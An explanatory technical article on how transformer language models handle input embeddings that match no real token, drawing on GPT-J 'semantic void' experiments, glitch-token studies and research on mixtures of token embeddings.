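# Whether transformer language models process off-manifold input embeddings like ordinary tokens

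## How vectors enter a language model, and what off-manifold means

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The network can only do arithmetic, so it first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does all later processing on vectors. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can skip this conversion and put in a vector that belongs to no token. People do this to adapt a model with little computation, to feed it images, to study how it works, or for elicitation, which means searching for an input that makes a model show a behaviour or ability it does not show by default. How much such experiments reveal depends on whether the model processes these vectors as it processes ordinary tokens. This is hard to tell from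 the output alone, because the model returns an answer for any vectors it is given.

### From a token to a probability

Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and passes vectors of 4,096 numbers between them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The same paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, while Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* gives 128,256. The extra 256 seem to be special markers. In the configuration file of an NVIDIA variant on Hugging Face, the beginning-of-text marker is number 128,000, the first after the ordinary vocabulary (counting from zero).

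Suppose a prompt contains the word "apples". A separate program, the tokenizer, converts it to a whole number, which the model uses to look up a row in its embedding table, a learned grid of 128,256 rows by 4,096 columns. That row is the input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer at that position. Some other models, such as the transformer that *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) analyses, add a second learned vector to the row to encode its position in the text. Llama 3 passes the row to the first layer unchanged and encodes position later, by rotating the vectors that its attention layers compare.

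That row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs so far, although a later layer can delete earlier content by adding its negative. An activation is the value of the stream at a given layer and position.

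Each Llama layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, using heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Each head computes a value, v_j = W_V x_j, from the stream x_j at each position j. For position i, it then forms a weighted sum of the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at i. W_V and W_O are learned matrices. To get the weights A_ij, the head compares a "query" vector made at position i with a "key" vector made at each position j and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so an unusual vector in fifth place can disturb only the fifth position and those after it.

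The feed-forward part (also called an MLP) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. In the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, a rescaling step comes before both attention and the feed-forward part. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final position's vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then chooses a token and uses its number to look up its row in the table, so in ordinary use each generated token also enters the model as a row of the table.

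### Why any vector will do

The look-up is the only step that needs a real token. Matrix multiplication, rescaling and softmax work on any list of 4,096 numbers. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* notes that the model "is not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary". Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation lists an argument called inputs_embeds, which lets a programmer pass vectors in place of token numbers. The invariants listed in vLLM's Llama code concern shapes, meaning how many vectors there are and how long they are. vLLM also warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash its engine, but it gives no such warning about their values.

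Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion mathematically in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They wrote out a generalised transformer that accepts continuous input, and noted that their derivation never assumes a vector is the embedding of a token. Existing models can therefore take in vectors from between token embeddings without modification.

The NVIDIA configuration file specifies 16 bits for each number, so a single input position has 2^65,536 possible bit patterns, while the embedding table has 128,256 rows. The layers were trained on those rows and on earlier versions of them, since the table also changes during training. Ordinary training on text doesn't aim to shape how the layers handle any other vector. They may still handle it sensibly, because neural networks are smooth functions and nearby inputs tend to give nearby outputs.

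The final softmax produces a proper probability distribution for every input, so neither the absence of an error message nor a confident prediction shows that the model has processed a vector meaningfully. The vector's length also matters when interpreting experiments. The rescaling step divides a vector by the typical size of its entries before a layer reads it, so the first attention layer gets nearly the same input if the vector is made a hundred times longer. But the stream keeps the full length, so what the first layers add is a hundred times smaller relative to the longer vector and changes its direction correspondingly less. Inserting a vector of unusual length therefore changes both the input and the early layers' relative influence on it.

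### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

In geometry, a manifold is a space that looks flat close up, such as a curved sheet inside a larger space. Writers on language models use the word loosely, and when they call a vector "off-manifold" they may mean one of three things.

"Off-manifold" may mean that the vector is not a row of the embedding table. Marro and colleagues call the set of rows the space of valid embeddings and point out that it is finite, so by this standard almost every vector is off-manifold. Changing one number in the row for "apples" by a millionth would produce an off-manifold vector, though hardly anyone would expect so small a change to affect the model noticeably.

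From here on, "off-manifold vector" has a more useful meaning, which is an input embedding outside the token region. The token region is the part of embedding space that contains the real token embeddings and the points near them. The slightly altered "apples" is still inside it. Whether a vector further out is also inside depends on how one measures distance, where one draws the boundary, and what shape the region has, which has to be measured.

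In the remaining sense, a vector is off-manifold if it causes activations in later layers that are unlike natural activations, the ones that arise when the model reads real text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations gather on or near thin, low-dimensional sets, and that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it strays from them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses a stricter test, whether some prompt produces exactly the same activation. It proves that, in a model with realistic random starting weights, adding a random direction to the activations almost surely leads to a state no prompt reaches, and it extends the result to trained models. As with table membership, the drawback of this test is that a negligible change is enough to fail it.

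A vector outside the token region might still produce familiar activations if the early layers pull it back towards them. Strange activations may also arise from ordinary token vectors. For example, a sequence of real tokens in an unnatural order consists entirely of rows of the embedding table but does not resemble ordinary text.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, deliberately made such strings. They took an ordinary prompt, had the model write 100 documents in response, and then searched for other tokens that made those documents as likely as possible. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of fragments in mixed alphabets ending in "of stars efect". They compared prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.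 The garbled string had a divergence of 4.4 from the original prompt, compared with 16.3 for a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4. The garbled prompts also worked on other models. The team gave 100 of them to Gemini Pro, and a GPT-4 judge gave 75 of the responses the top mark for answering the original prompt.

Text made of real tokens isn't necessarily natural. The activations that a garbled string causes are text-reachable, which means that some sequence of real tokens produces them, but they may not resemble the activations that ordinary text, such as a newspaper article, produces. Similar output isn't enough to tell whether they do.

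### Four kinds of vector, three tests

The vectors that people insert differ mainly in where they come from, and this affects what one should expect of them.

A random vector has no connection to the model, so if the model can process it, the explanation must lie in the model and not in the vector. A mixed vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, such as (1 − α) times the embedding of "apples" plus α times the embedding of "bananas". It shares some properties with those embeddings and may well lie inside the token region.

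A soft prompt, by contrast, consists of one or more input embeddings trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Because training adjusts these embeddings until the model gives the desired output, that output is little evidence of how the model produced it.

The last kind comes from another system. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions multimodal encoders, which turn images or other media into vectors, and retrieval pipelines, which fetch documents. It matters whether the encoder or the language model was trained to fit the other. A model can be trained on a great many image vectors, whereas Llama 3 8B was never trained on random vectors.

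Off-manifold vectors usually appear alongside ordinary text. vLLM's chat interface, for instance, lets a user place blocks of embeddings before, between or after pieces of text, and most experiments surround the off-manifold vector with a normal question. The surrounding words may account for most of the result, so it is easy to overestimate how well the model processes the vector itself. The claim that a model processes a vector "like a natural input" therefore needs three separate tests.

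A model passes the output test if its reply is coherent and fits the vector. A model that ignored the vector and answered from the surrounding words would still write coherent sentences, so the experimenter has to show that changing the vector changes the reply appropriately. The divergence that Melamed and colleagues used is one way to measure this, provided there is a natural prompt to compare with.

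The internal-state test is whether the activations resemble those that text causes. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) supplies a workable rule for judging this. It collects activations at the last token of many prompts, reduces them to fewer dimensions and models how far they spread. An activation counts as out-of-distribution if it lies beyond the distance that contains 95% of the distribution. By construction, this rule rejects about one natural activation in twenty. It also misses abnormalities in the discarded dimensions, and its results depend on which prompts served as the reference. It is still far better than requiring exact equality, which hardly anything can meet.

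A model could pass both of these tests without having access to what the vector contains. The content test is whether the model can use and describe that content, for example by answering questions about it or combining it with facts from elsewhere. Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions of this kind about a blend of "apples" and "bananas". The model agreed at every mixing ratio that the blend was a fruit, and for intermediate blends it gave green as the most common colour. These answers do well on the output test. They are only partial evidence of passing the content test, since green might be a safe guess for a fruit, and they provide no evidence about the internal-state test.

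### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Much of the evidence on internal states relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers train an SAE on a large number of natural activations from one layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ f_k d_k, where d_k is a fixed direction for feature k and b is a constant. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "French" or "legal language". The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Like the language model, an SAE returns an output for any input, so it will still list some features for an activation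 unlike its training data. If the reconstruction error is large, those features account for only part of the activation. A small error doesn't prove that the activation resembles natural ones, because familiar features can occur in a combination that text never produces.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the standard method, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* describes it, the experimenter adds λv to the activation at every position, where λ sets the strength. The direction v is usually the difference between the average activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it grants. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself, and that stronger steering brings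 out more of the wanted concept but risks degrading the text. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. A basin is a region of activation space within which later layers bring nearby activations closer together.

A steered activation is one kind of synthetic activation, meaning an activation that an experimenter constructs and inserts. Experiments with synthetic activations usually intervene in the middle of the network, so their results don't necessarily apply to vectors inserted at the input. A change to the residual stream halfway through Llama 3 8B passes through only the remaining 16 layers. An unusual input embedding passes through all 32, and the early layers may move it closer to typical activations or further from them.

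## Where real token embeddings lie, and how random vectors away from them are read

To call a vector off-manifold, one has to know where the real token embeddings lie. Watkins (2023), who posts on the forum LessWrong as mwatkins, measured this for GPT-J in *Mapping the semantic void*. GPT-J is an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Though it is old, its embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, the same number as Llama 3 8B's, and Watkins later used it for a long series of experiments with random input embeddings.

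### The cloud of tokens

GPT-J has 50,257 real tokens. Nearly all of their embeddings have a length close to 2, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. The average of all the embeddings, called the centroid, is 1.718 from the origin. More than 95% of the embeddings are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, forming a second thin shell, so Watkins described the token region as the intersection of the two shells. About 500 tokens are farther from the centroid than the second shell, at distances up to 1.3, and about 1,000 are closer, some as close as 0.06.

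Commenters on the post pointed out that a single cloud of random points would look the same, so this structure need not be a product of training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the squared distance from any reference point is a sum of thousands of small terms, which varies little relative to its size, so the cloud looks like a thin shell from any reference point. The measured distances are consistent with this explanation. If each token's offset from the centroid is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid, Pythagoras gives an embedding length of √(1.718² + 1²) ≈ 1.99, which is the radius of the outer shell. Watkins accepted the point and added a note to his post.

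It's simpler to picture GPT-J's token embeddings as one cloud centred well away from the origin. That offset is surprising, because random vectors would mostly cancel out and average near zero. The embeddings evidently share a large common component, which one commenter guessed might encode something like "a concept exists here".

### Why a random vector misses every token

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any given token embedding. The cosine of the angle between them measures how closely they line up, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the random vector has length 1 and the axes are chosen so that the token lies along the first one, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/n on average. A typical cosine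 therefore has magnitude 1/√n. This is 0.58 in three dimensions, but only 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, which puts the random direction within about one degree of perpendicular.

Even with 50,257 tokens, a random vector would be nearly perpendicular to the closest one if the token directions were independent. The cosine between them would be about 4/64, an angle of roughly 86 degrees.

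A random point at distance 1 from the centroid is as far from the centroid as an ordinary token is, but it lies about √2 (1.4) from nearly every token. The centroid itself is closer to most tokens. Being in the shell is therefore weak evidence of being in the token region, because the tokens and their surroundings take up a tiny part of the shell.

### Testing for a smooth surface

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether tokens lie on a manifold in the strict mathematical sense. For a given token, they counted how many others lie within a radius r. If the tokens were spread evenly over a flat d-dimensional surface, this count would grow as r^d. Doubling the radius would quadruple the count on a sheet of paper and multiply it by eight in a room. A plot of log count against log r would then be a straight line with slope d. If the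 slope changes significantly, the neighbourhood has different dimensions at different scales, and the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, a fiber bundle, which is roughly a surface with some thickness. At small radii, the count grows in the directions of both the surface and its thickness, while at larger radii only the surface directions matter. The slope can therefore fall but not rise as the radius grows. They set the significance threshold at 0.001.

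| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle (small / large radius) | Median dimension (small / large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, roughly as many as chance would produce at that threshold without correction. But Robinson and colleagues say that the p-values they list account for multiple testing, and the smallest for each model is below one in a million, so chance doesn't explain the strongest cases. For the other tokens, failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't confirm it. A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but very sharply curved.

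The variation in dimension is better evidence against a single smooth surface. In GPT-2, the estimated small-radius dimension is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. A distance of 0.5 may therefore be small near one token and large near another, and no single cut-off distance marks the edge of the token region.

Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to give less stable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities carry through to the output of a "generic" transformer, meaning one with almost any choice of weights. The number of output tokens, m, must be greater than 2wd/ℓ and no greater than w, where w is the length of the context, d is the dimension of a surface that contains the tokens, and ℓ is the number of coordinates in an embedding. For Mistral 7B, with d = 48 and w and ℓ both 4,096, 97 output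 tokens are enough. But training doesn't choose weights generically, and Robinson and colleagues left testing whether answers vary more to future experiments.

### Tokens that the model hardly learned

Even real tokens can have embeddings that the model rarely processed in training. If a string is in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurs in the training text, its embedding stays close to its random initial values. Watkins gives this as the consensus explanation of "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", which GPT-J, several GPT-3 models and the early ChatGPT failed to repeat when asked. These tokens first drew attention because they kept appearing as the tokens closest to the centres of clusters of GPT-J embeddings. Many are unusually close to the centroid of all the embeddings ("inventoryQuantity" is at a distance of 0.326), while others are unusually far from it.

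In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search for under-trained tokens, using a test that looks for tokens a model can't repeat. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes such failures to under-training, in which a token occurs too few times for a stable embedding to form.

Current models have such tokens too. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed at least one task on 22,026 tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model, did so on 29,451 (11.86%). These figures overstate the number of under-trained tokens, perhaps by a lot, because a model may miscount the letters of a word that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

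In one example from Tang and colleagues, "fortawesome" is a single token, and the model describes a fort-building game when asked about it. With a space in the middle, the string becomes ordinary tokens, and the model correctly describes an icon library. To repair glitch tokens without changing the text, Tang and colleagues replaced each one with a series of ordinary tokens that has exactly the same characters. This fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average across ten models. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with training, since smaller pieces make spelling and counting easier. The repair is still informative because it changed only the embedding rows that entered the first layer and left the text and the weights the same.

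*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier project, GlitchProber, found that glitch tokens cause attention patterns and middle-layer values that deviate markedly from the usual ones. So a vector can belong to the embedding table and still fail the internal-state test.

### What normalisation removes and what it leaves

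A random vector can differ from a token in length as well as in direction, and a transformer handles the two differently. The rescaling step before each layer comes in two common forms. GPT-J uses LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x and σ² is their variance. Llama and Mistral models use RMSNorm, which omits the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / √(m + ε)

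where m is the mean of the squared entries. In both formulas, γ and β are learned lists of numbers that multiply or shift each entry separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length of x therefore cancels out, unless x is so short that ε matters.

The residual stream, however, keeps the full length of x, and the update u that a layer adds to it doesn't grow to match. Suppose u has length 1 and is perpendicular to x. If x also has length 1, the sum points 45 degrees away from x. If x has length 10, the angle is arctan(1/10), or about 6 degrees, and if x has length 100, it is about 0.6 degrees. Even if each of GPT-J's 28 layers added an update of length 1 in the same perpendicular direction, a vector of length 100 would turn by only about 16 degrees. Real updates differ in length and aren't exactly perpendicular to the stream, but they still tend to turn a very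 long vector only slightly, so what earlier layers add at that position has little effect on later ones.

### Asking GPT-J to define a random vector

Watkins put custom vectors, which he calls "nokens", in place of a word in this prompt:

A typical definition of '<noken>' is "

He sampled 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid and sorted GPT-J's completions by theme.

| Distance from the centroid | What GPT-J wrote |
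|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | Variants of "a person who is a member of a group" |
| About 1, where the tokens lie | Still mostly group membership, with some definitions about authority, states of being and the ability to do something |
| 1 to 2.4 | Also religious groups, royalty and holes, with animals from about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4 |
| 5 to 10 | The greatest variety, with many small, round or pointed things and pieces of wood, metal, cloth or stone |
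| Beyond 500 | Mostly people in a group "united by some common characteristic" |

The replies to these random vectors are grammatical and look like dictionary entries. They vary most well outside the shell where the tokens lie, and very little inside it. For *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024), Watkins sampled 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. Of the resulting definitions, 62.9% were about group membership, 13.4% about being able to do something, 10.5% about making something and 6.9% about states of being. Random points at token-like distances almost never produced the kind of definition that fits an ordinary noun such as "broccoli".

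The definitions depend partly on the wording of the prompt. When Watkins used "According to the dictionary, '<noken>' means", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'". With "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". Definitions about people and groups disappeared at that distance but returned further out, and at a distance of 10,000 more than three quarters were about group membership. Near the centroid, the prompt seems to supply nearly all of the content.

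The layers of themes appear only if one measures distance from the centroid. At the origin, GPT-J gives the usual group definition, but random vectors only 0.05 away give the variety found about 1.7 from the centroid. Normalisation helps explain this, because it makes the first layer's output depend mainly on a vector's direction, and a tiny step from the origin can give the vector any direction.

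### Moving a real token away from its place

It is hard to judge whether a reply fits a random vector, because the vector has no meaning to compare it with. Moving a real token's embedding avoids this problem, because the original word has a known meaning. Watkins had noticed the generic definitions while moving embeddings in this way. He had found directions in GPT-J's embeddings that encode a word's first letter, and he could make the model name the wrong letter by subtracting one of them. The model usually still defined the word correctly, but when he subtracted much more, it defined "hatred" as a person who belongs to a group.

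*Mapping the semantic void II* (2024) took ten words that GPT-J defines well and moved each embedding along the straight line from the centroid through it. GPT-J defined "broccoli" as a vegetable at distances from about 0.54 to 145, although its real embedding is at about 1. It defined "transistor" as an electronic device from about 0.56 to 126. The correct definition of "radio" lasted until about 177, that of "London" until about 201 and that of "trumpet" until about 227. Outside these ranges, the definitions usually went back to members and non-members of groups. Some definitions were intermediate. At one distance "broccoli" was "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family", and "Laos" was defined as various communist parties as its embedding moved outward.

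Random displacements destroy meaning much sooner. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, Watkins added randomly directed vectors to the embeddings of ten common words, using 100 vectors at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. The right definition became steadily rarer as the noise grew, though traces survived even at 4.6. He then repeated the test, rescaling each resulting vector to the token's own distance from the centroid so that it stayed in the shell. Almost nothing of the definition remained once these rescaled vectors were more than 1 away from the token.

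Watkins took this to mean that a token's meaning can persist far out from the centroid but not around it. The contrast is real, but part of it comes from how the distances are labelled. Noise of length 4.6 leaves a vector only about 1.27 from the token after rescaling, so "more than 1 away" already describes a vector that is mostly noise. Rescaling also makes the token's offset a smaller part of the first layer's input, because it shrinks the offset along with the noise but leaves the shared centroid component at full size. If the centroid, the token's own offset and the noise are perpendicular to one another, the offset is about 50% as long as the original embedding, 20% as long as the vector with noise of length 4.6 added, and only 11% as long as the rescaled vector.

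When Watkins moved a randomly sampled vector by 0.1, GPT-J usually still gave exactly the same definition, so stability under small changes doesn't show that a vector stands for a concept. A smooth function should be stable in this way, and choosing the most likely word at each step hides small changes in the probabilities. When he interpolated between two token embeddings, the definition usually switched from one word's meaning to the other's about halfway.

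### Fifteen other models

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins extended the experiment to fifteen more base models, which are trained only to continue text. They were two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four OpenLLaMA models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. He sampled 50 vectors at each of a range of distances, and adjusted the range for models whose tokens don't cluster around a distance of 1. The average token distance is 3.39 in GPT-2 small and 0.17 in Mistral 7B.

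Group membership was the most common theme across the sixteen models, but some much more specific definitions also recurred. Eight models, including GPT-J, defined at least one vector as a person who doesn't belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Ten defined one as a non-member of the Church of England, and nine as a non-member of the clergy. At very large distances, the two GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense, while most of the others still gave definitions about groups.

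These results make it unlikely that the themes come from an accident in GPT-J's weights. Their agreement is less surprising than agreement among sixteen independent results would be, because all the models learned from internet text and several belong to the same family. The largest has 12 billion parameters, so these runs don't show how the much larger assistant models of 2026 would define a random vector.

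### Why the answers are so generic

Commenters most often suggested normalisation as the explanation, and one of them, under *Mapping the semantic void II*, described how it might work. An early attention head might mark the vector's position as "the word to be defined", and a later head, at the end of the prompt, might use that mark to retrieve the word's meaning. The mark has a limited size, so if the vector is very large, normalisation would make the mark negligible. The later head would then retrieve nothing, and the model would fall back on a definition that suits almost any noun. The commenter stressed that this was an unchecked guess.

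Watkins's figures allow a partial check. Because he measures distance from the centroid, moving a token outwards changes both its direction and its length from the origin. But at a distance of 125 the centroid component is already negligible, and between 125 and 230 the direction changes by less than half a degree. The first layer's normalised input is therefore almost the same throughout this range, yet "transistor", "broccoli", "radio", "London" and "trumpet" all lose their meanings within it. As the vector gets longer, everything the layers add becomes smaller relative to it. The length of the residual stream is therefore a good explanation for the generic definitions at large distances.

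Vector length can't explain the results near the centroid. A vector 0.5 from the centroid is about 1.79 long and a real token embedding about 1.99, so the layers' updates have nearly the same relative effect on both. Direction matters more here, because the part that distinguishes one vector from another is only 28% as long as the whole vector at a distance of 0.5, compared with 50% at 1 and 95% at 5. Near the centroid, the first layer's input is therefore mostly what all tokens have in common. This would also explain why variety peaks at distances of 5 to 10, where the distinguishing part dominates but the vector isn't yet so long that the layers' updates have little effect. Another commenter proposed instead that those distances suit concepts that normally take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander". Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the activations, and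 Watkins looked only at the text.

He came to doubt the normalisation account because of a simple control. He gave the models the prompt with nothing between the quotation marks:

A typical definition of '' would be '

This prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so there is no unusual vector to normalise. GPT-J's answer was still a person who is a member of a group, and Pythia 2.8B and 12B both answered with a non-member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The GPT-4 base model gave "A person who is not a member of the clergy". Watkins concluded from these results that normalisation plays no central role.

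That conclusion is too strong. The control shows that the odd definitions can appear without an odd vector, so one shouldn't take them as a map of what GPT-J stores in remote parts of its embedding space. But a model may lack a usable word because the prompt contains none, because the vector has too little individual content, or because the vector is so long that later heads can't find it. In each case, the model would be guessing at the definition of a missing word, and normalisation can still be what causes this when the vector is very long.

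Glitch tokens fit the same pattern. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and " davidjl" as "A person who is not a Jew". Both tokens have rows in GPT-3's embedding table, but Watkins couldn't check where they lie because OpenAI hasn't published the embeddings.

A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* used the idea of an absent word to explain definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing". In this explanation, the model starts with a common pattern, a general noun that doesn't meet some condition. When it has to supply the condition, attention retrieves no information about the word, so the model falls back on the simpler pattern of repeating a recent noun. The commenter predicted that blocking attention to the first "thing" should produce a sensible condition, and that the decision to repeat the noun should form in an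 earlier layer than it does for a real word. No one reported results of such a test in the discussion that followed.

Greedy decoding may explain why the model mentions Mormons, which the absence of a word doesn't explain. At temperature zero, a program always takes the most likely next token, and a series of likely steps can end in an unlikely sentence. "A person who is not a member of the" is vague enough to suit many nouns. "Church" is a natural next word, and only a few continuations are common after "Church of". A commenter who made this argument predicted that sampling at temperature 1, where the program draws each token according to its probability, would give a more representative set of definitions.

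Greedy decoding may also make the changes look more abrupt than they are. The reading of "Radio" switches from a person in authority to a device somewhere between 177.34 and 177.39. If two openings have probabilities of 49% and 51%, a tiny change in the vector can reverse their order and produce a different sentence. The internal computation may have changed gradually over a long distance.

The GPT-4 results suggest that greedy decoding isn't the whole explanation. At a temperature of 0.5, the base model still often defined the empty string as someone who isn't a Christian, Jew or Muslim. When Watkins supplied the opening "a person who is not a member of the Church", more than 30% of the sampled continuations named the Latter-day Saints, and nearly all the rest named the Church of England. These were small, informal tests of an empty string, not random vectors, and none used temperature 1.

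Training text probably determines the default. Another commenter gave the empty-string prompt to cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is one completion from one model, but it is as generic as "a member of a group" and would suit a mathematics textbook.

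## Vectors between real tokens

A mixture is a weighted average of token embeddings, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Unlike a random vector, it is made from known tokens, so an experimenter can check whether the model's output fits them. The model might process a mixture as a blend of its tokens, as one of them, or as something else.

### How close a mixture stays to its tokens

If two token embeddings a and b have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their midpoint m = (a + b)/2 has a squared length of (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, so its length is about 0.71. The dot product of m with a is 1/2, so the cosine between them is 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71 (an angle of 45 degrees), compared with about 0.016 for a random direction. The cosine falls as more embeddings are mixed, because an equal mixture of k perpendicular embeddings has a cosine of 1/√k with each. This is 0.45 for five embeddings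 and 0.1 for a hundred.

GPT-J's embeddings share a large common component, so they aren't perpendicular. The calculation applies roughly to their offsets from the centroid, and it predicts that midpoints lie about 0.7 from the centroid. Watkins measured about that distance in *Mapping the semantic void II*.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) suggests, as an intuition, that models can read mixtures without extra training because mixtures stay inside the convex hull of the embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-J's centroid, the equal mixture of all its tokens, is also inside the hull, yet the model gives it only the generic definition about groups.

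### Questions about a blend of apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues put mixtures of two words' embeddings into questions for six open models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. As the mixture moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to "Are ★ red?" (★ marks the mixture) changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked the models to repeat the word, only tokens related to apples and bananas got a noticeable probability, so the models weren't treating the mixture as some third word. A mixture of "cats" and "dogs" was always identified as an animal, but the answer to whether it meows depended on the mixing ratio.

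Like Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral called the intermediate fruit green. Marro and colleagues took this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation follows from a point about the softmax in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026). If the final scores for a mixture are the average of the scores for its two words, its probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the two words' probabilities rather than their ordinary average, and the geometric mean favours answers that both words allow.

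Suppose "apples" gives red 70%, green 25% and yellow 5%, and "bananas" gives yellow 70%, green 25% and red 5%. The geometric mean is √(0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19 for both red and yellow, and 0.25 for green. After rescaling, green has 40% and the other two have 30% each. Green becomes the most likely colour even though neither word favours it, and nothing in the calculation represents a new kind of fruit.

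To measure how common such effects are, Marro and colleagues wrote four yes/no questions for each of 50 pairs of objects. One question was about a property both objects have, two were about properties only one has, and one was about a property neither has. They could use 59% of the combinations of question and model, because interpolation requires both versions of a sentence to have the same number of tokens. In 20.8% of these, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range set by its values for the two real words. The share ranged from 9.5% for Gemma 2 to 32.4% for Llama 3.

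This figure would include a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.96 even if "yes" was correct throughout, so it isn't the share of answers that fitted neither word. Taking the geometric mean of the two words' answer distributions can also cause such a rise. If both words give "yes" a probability of 60% but divide the other 40% among different answers, the probability of "yes" can approach 100% midway between them.

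The changes were smooth but uneven. Marro and colleagues divided each curve's steepest slope by its total height. With the path between the words set to length 1, a steady change would score 1. The average was 6.2, so much of the change tended to happen in a narrow part of the path.

In their better-known "duration" experiments, they multiplied a token's weight in attention by a number below one and moved the positions closer together. With four shortened copies of "apple", the model's count could fall to three, two or one. Every token still entered the model as its own row of the embedding table, so these results show how models respond to altered attention and positions, not how they process new vectors.

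### Definitions between two words

Watkins used words with less in common. He took all 45 pairs of ten words and had GPT-J define nine evenly spaced points between each pair. The definition usually switched from the first word to the second at about the halfway point, and the first word's definition tended to become vague near the switch. He looked more closely at several of these switches and found them sharp, though greedy decoding may account for that.

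A few definitions combined the two words. A vector between "Laos" and "trumpet" was defined as a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and one between "purple" and "trumpet" as a flower with a trumpet-shaped, purple or red corolla. Other definitions suited neither word. For example, a vector between "London" and "radio" was defined as a place to drink and socialise.

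The geometry explains part of this. A midpoint contains each word's offset from the centroid at half strength. When Watkins moved single words towards the centroid, seven of the ten had lost their correct definition by the halfway mark, while "London", "DNA" and "trumpet" still had a recognisable one. So at many midpoints neither offset would be strong enough to produce its word's definition alone, and a generic answer isn't surprising. This is also consistent with "London" determining the midpoint definition in eight of its nine pairs. But "thief" determined the definition at its midpoint with "transistor", though neither word keeps its meaning at half strength, so the two offsets must interact in a way this account leaves out.

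### Following a mixture through the layers

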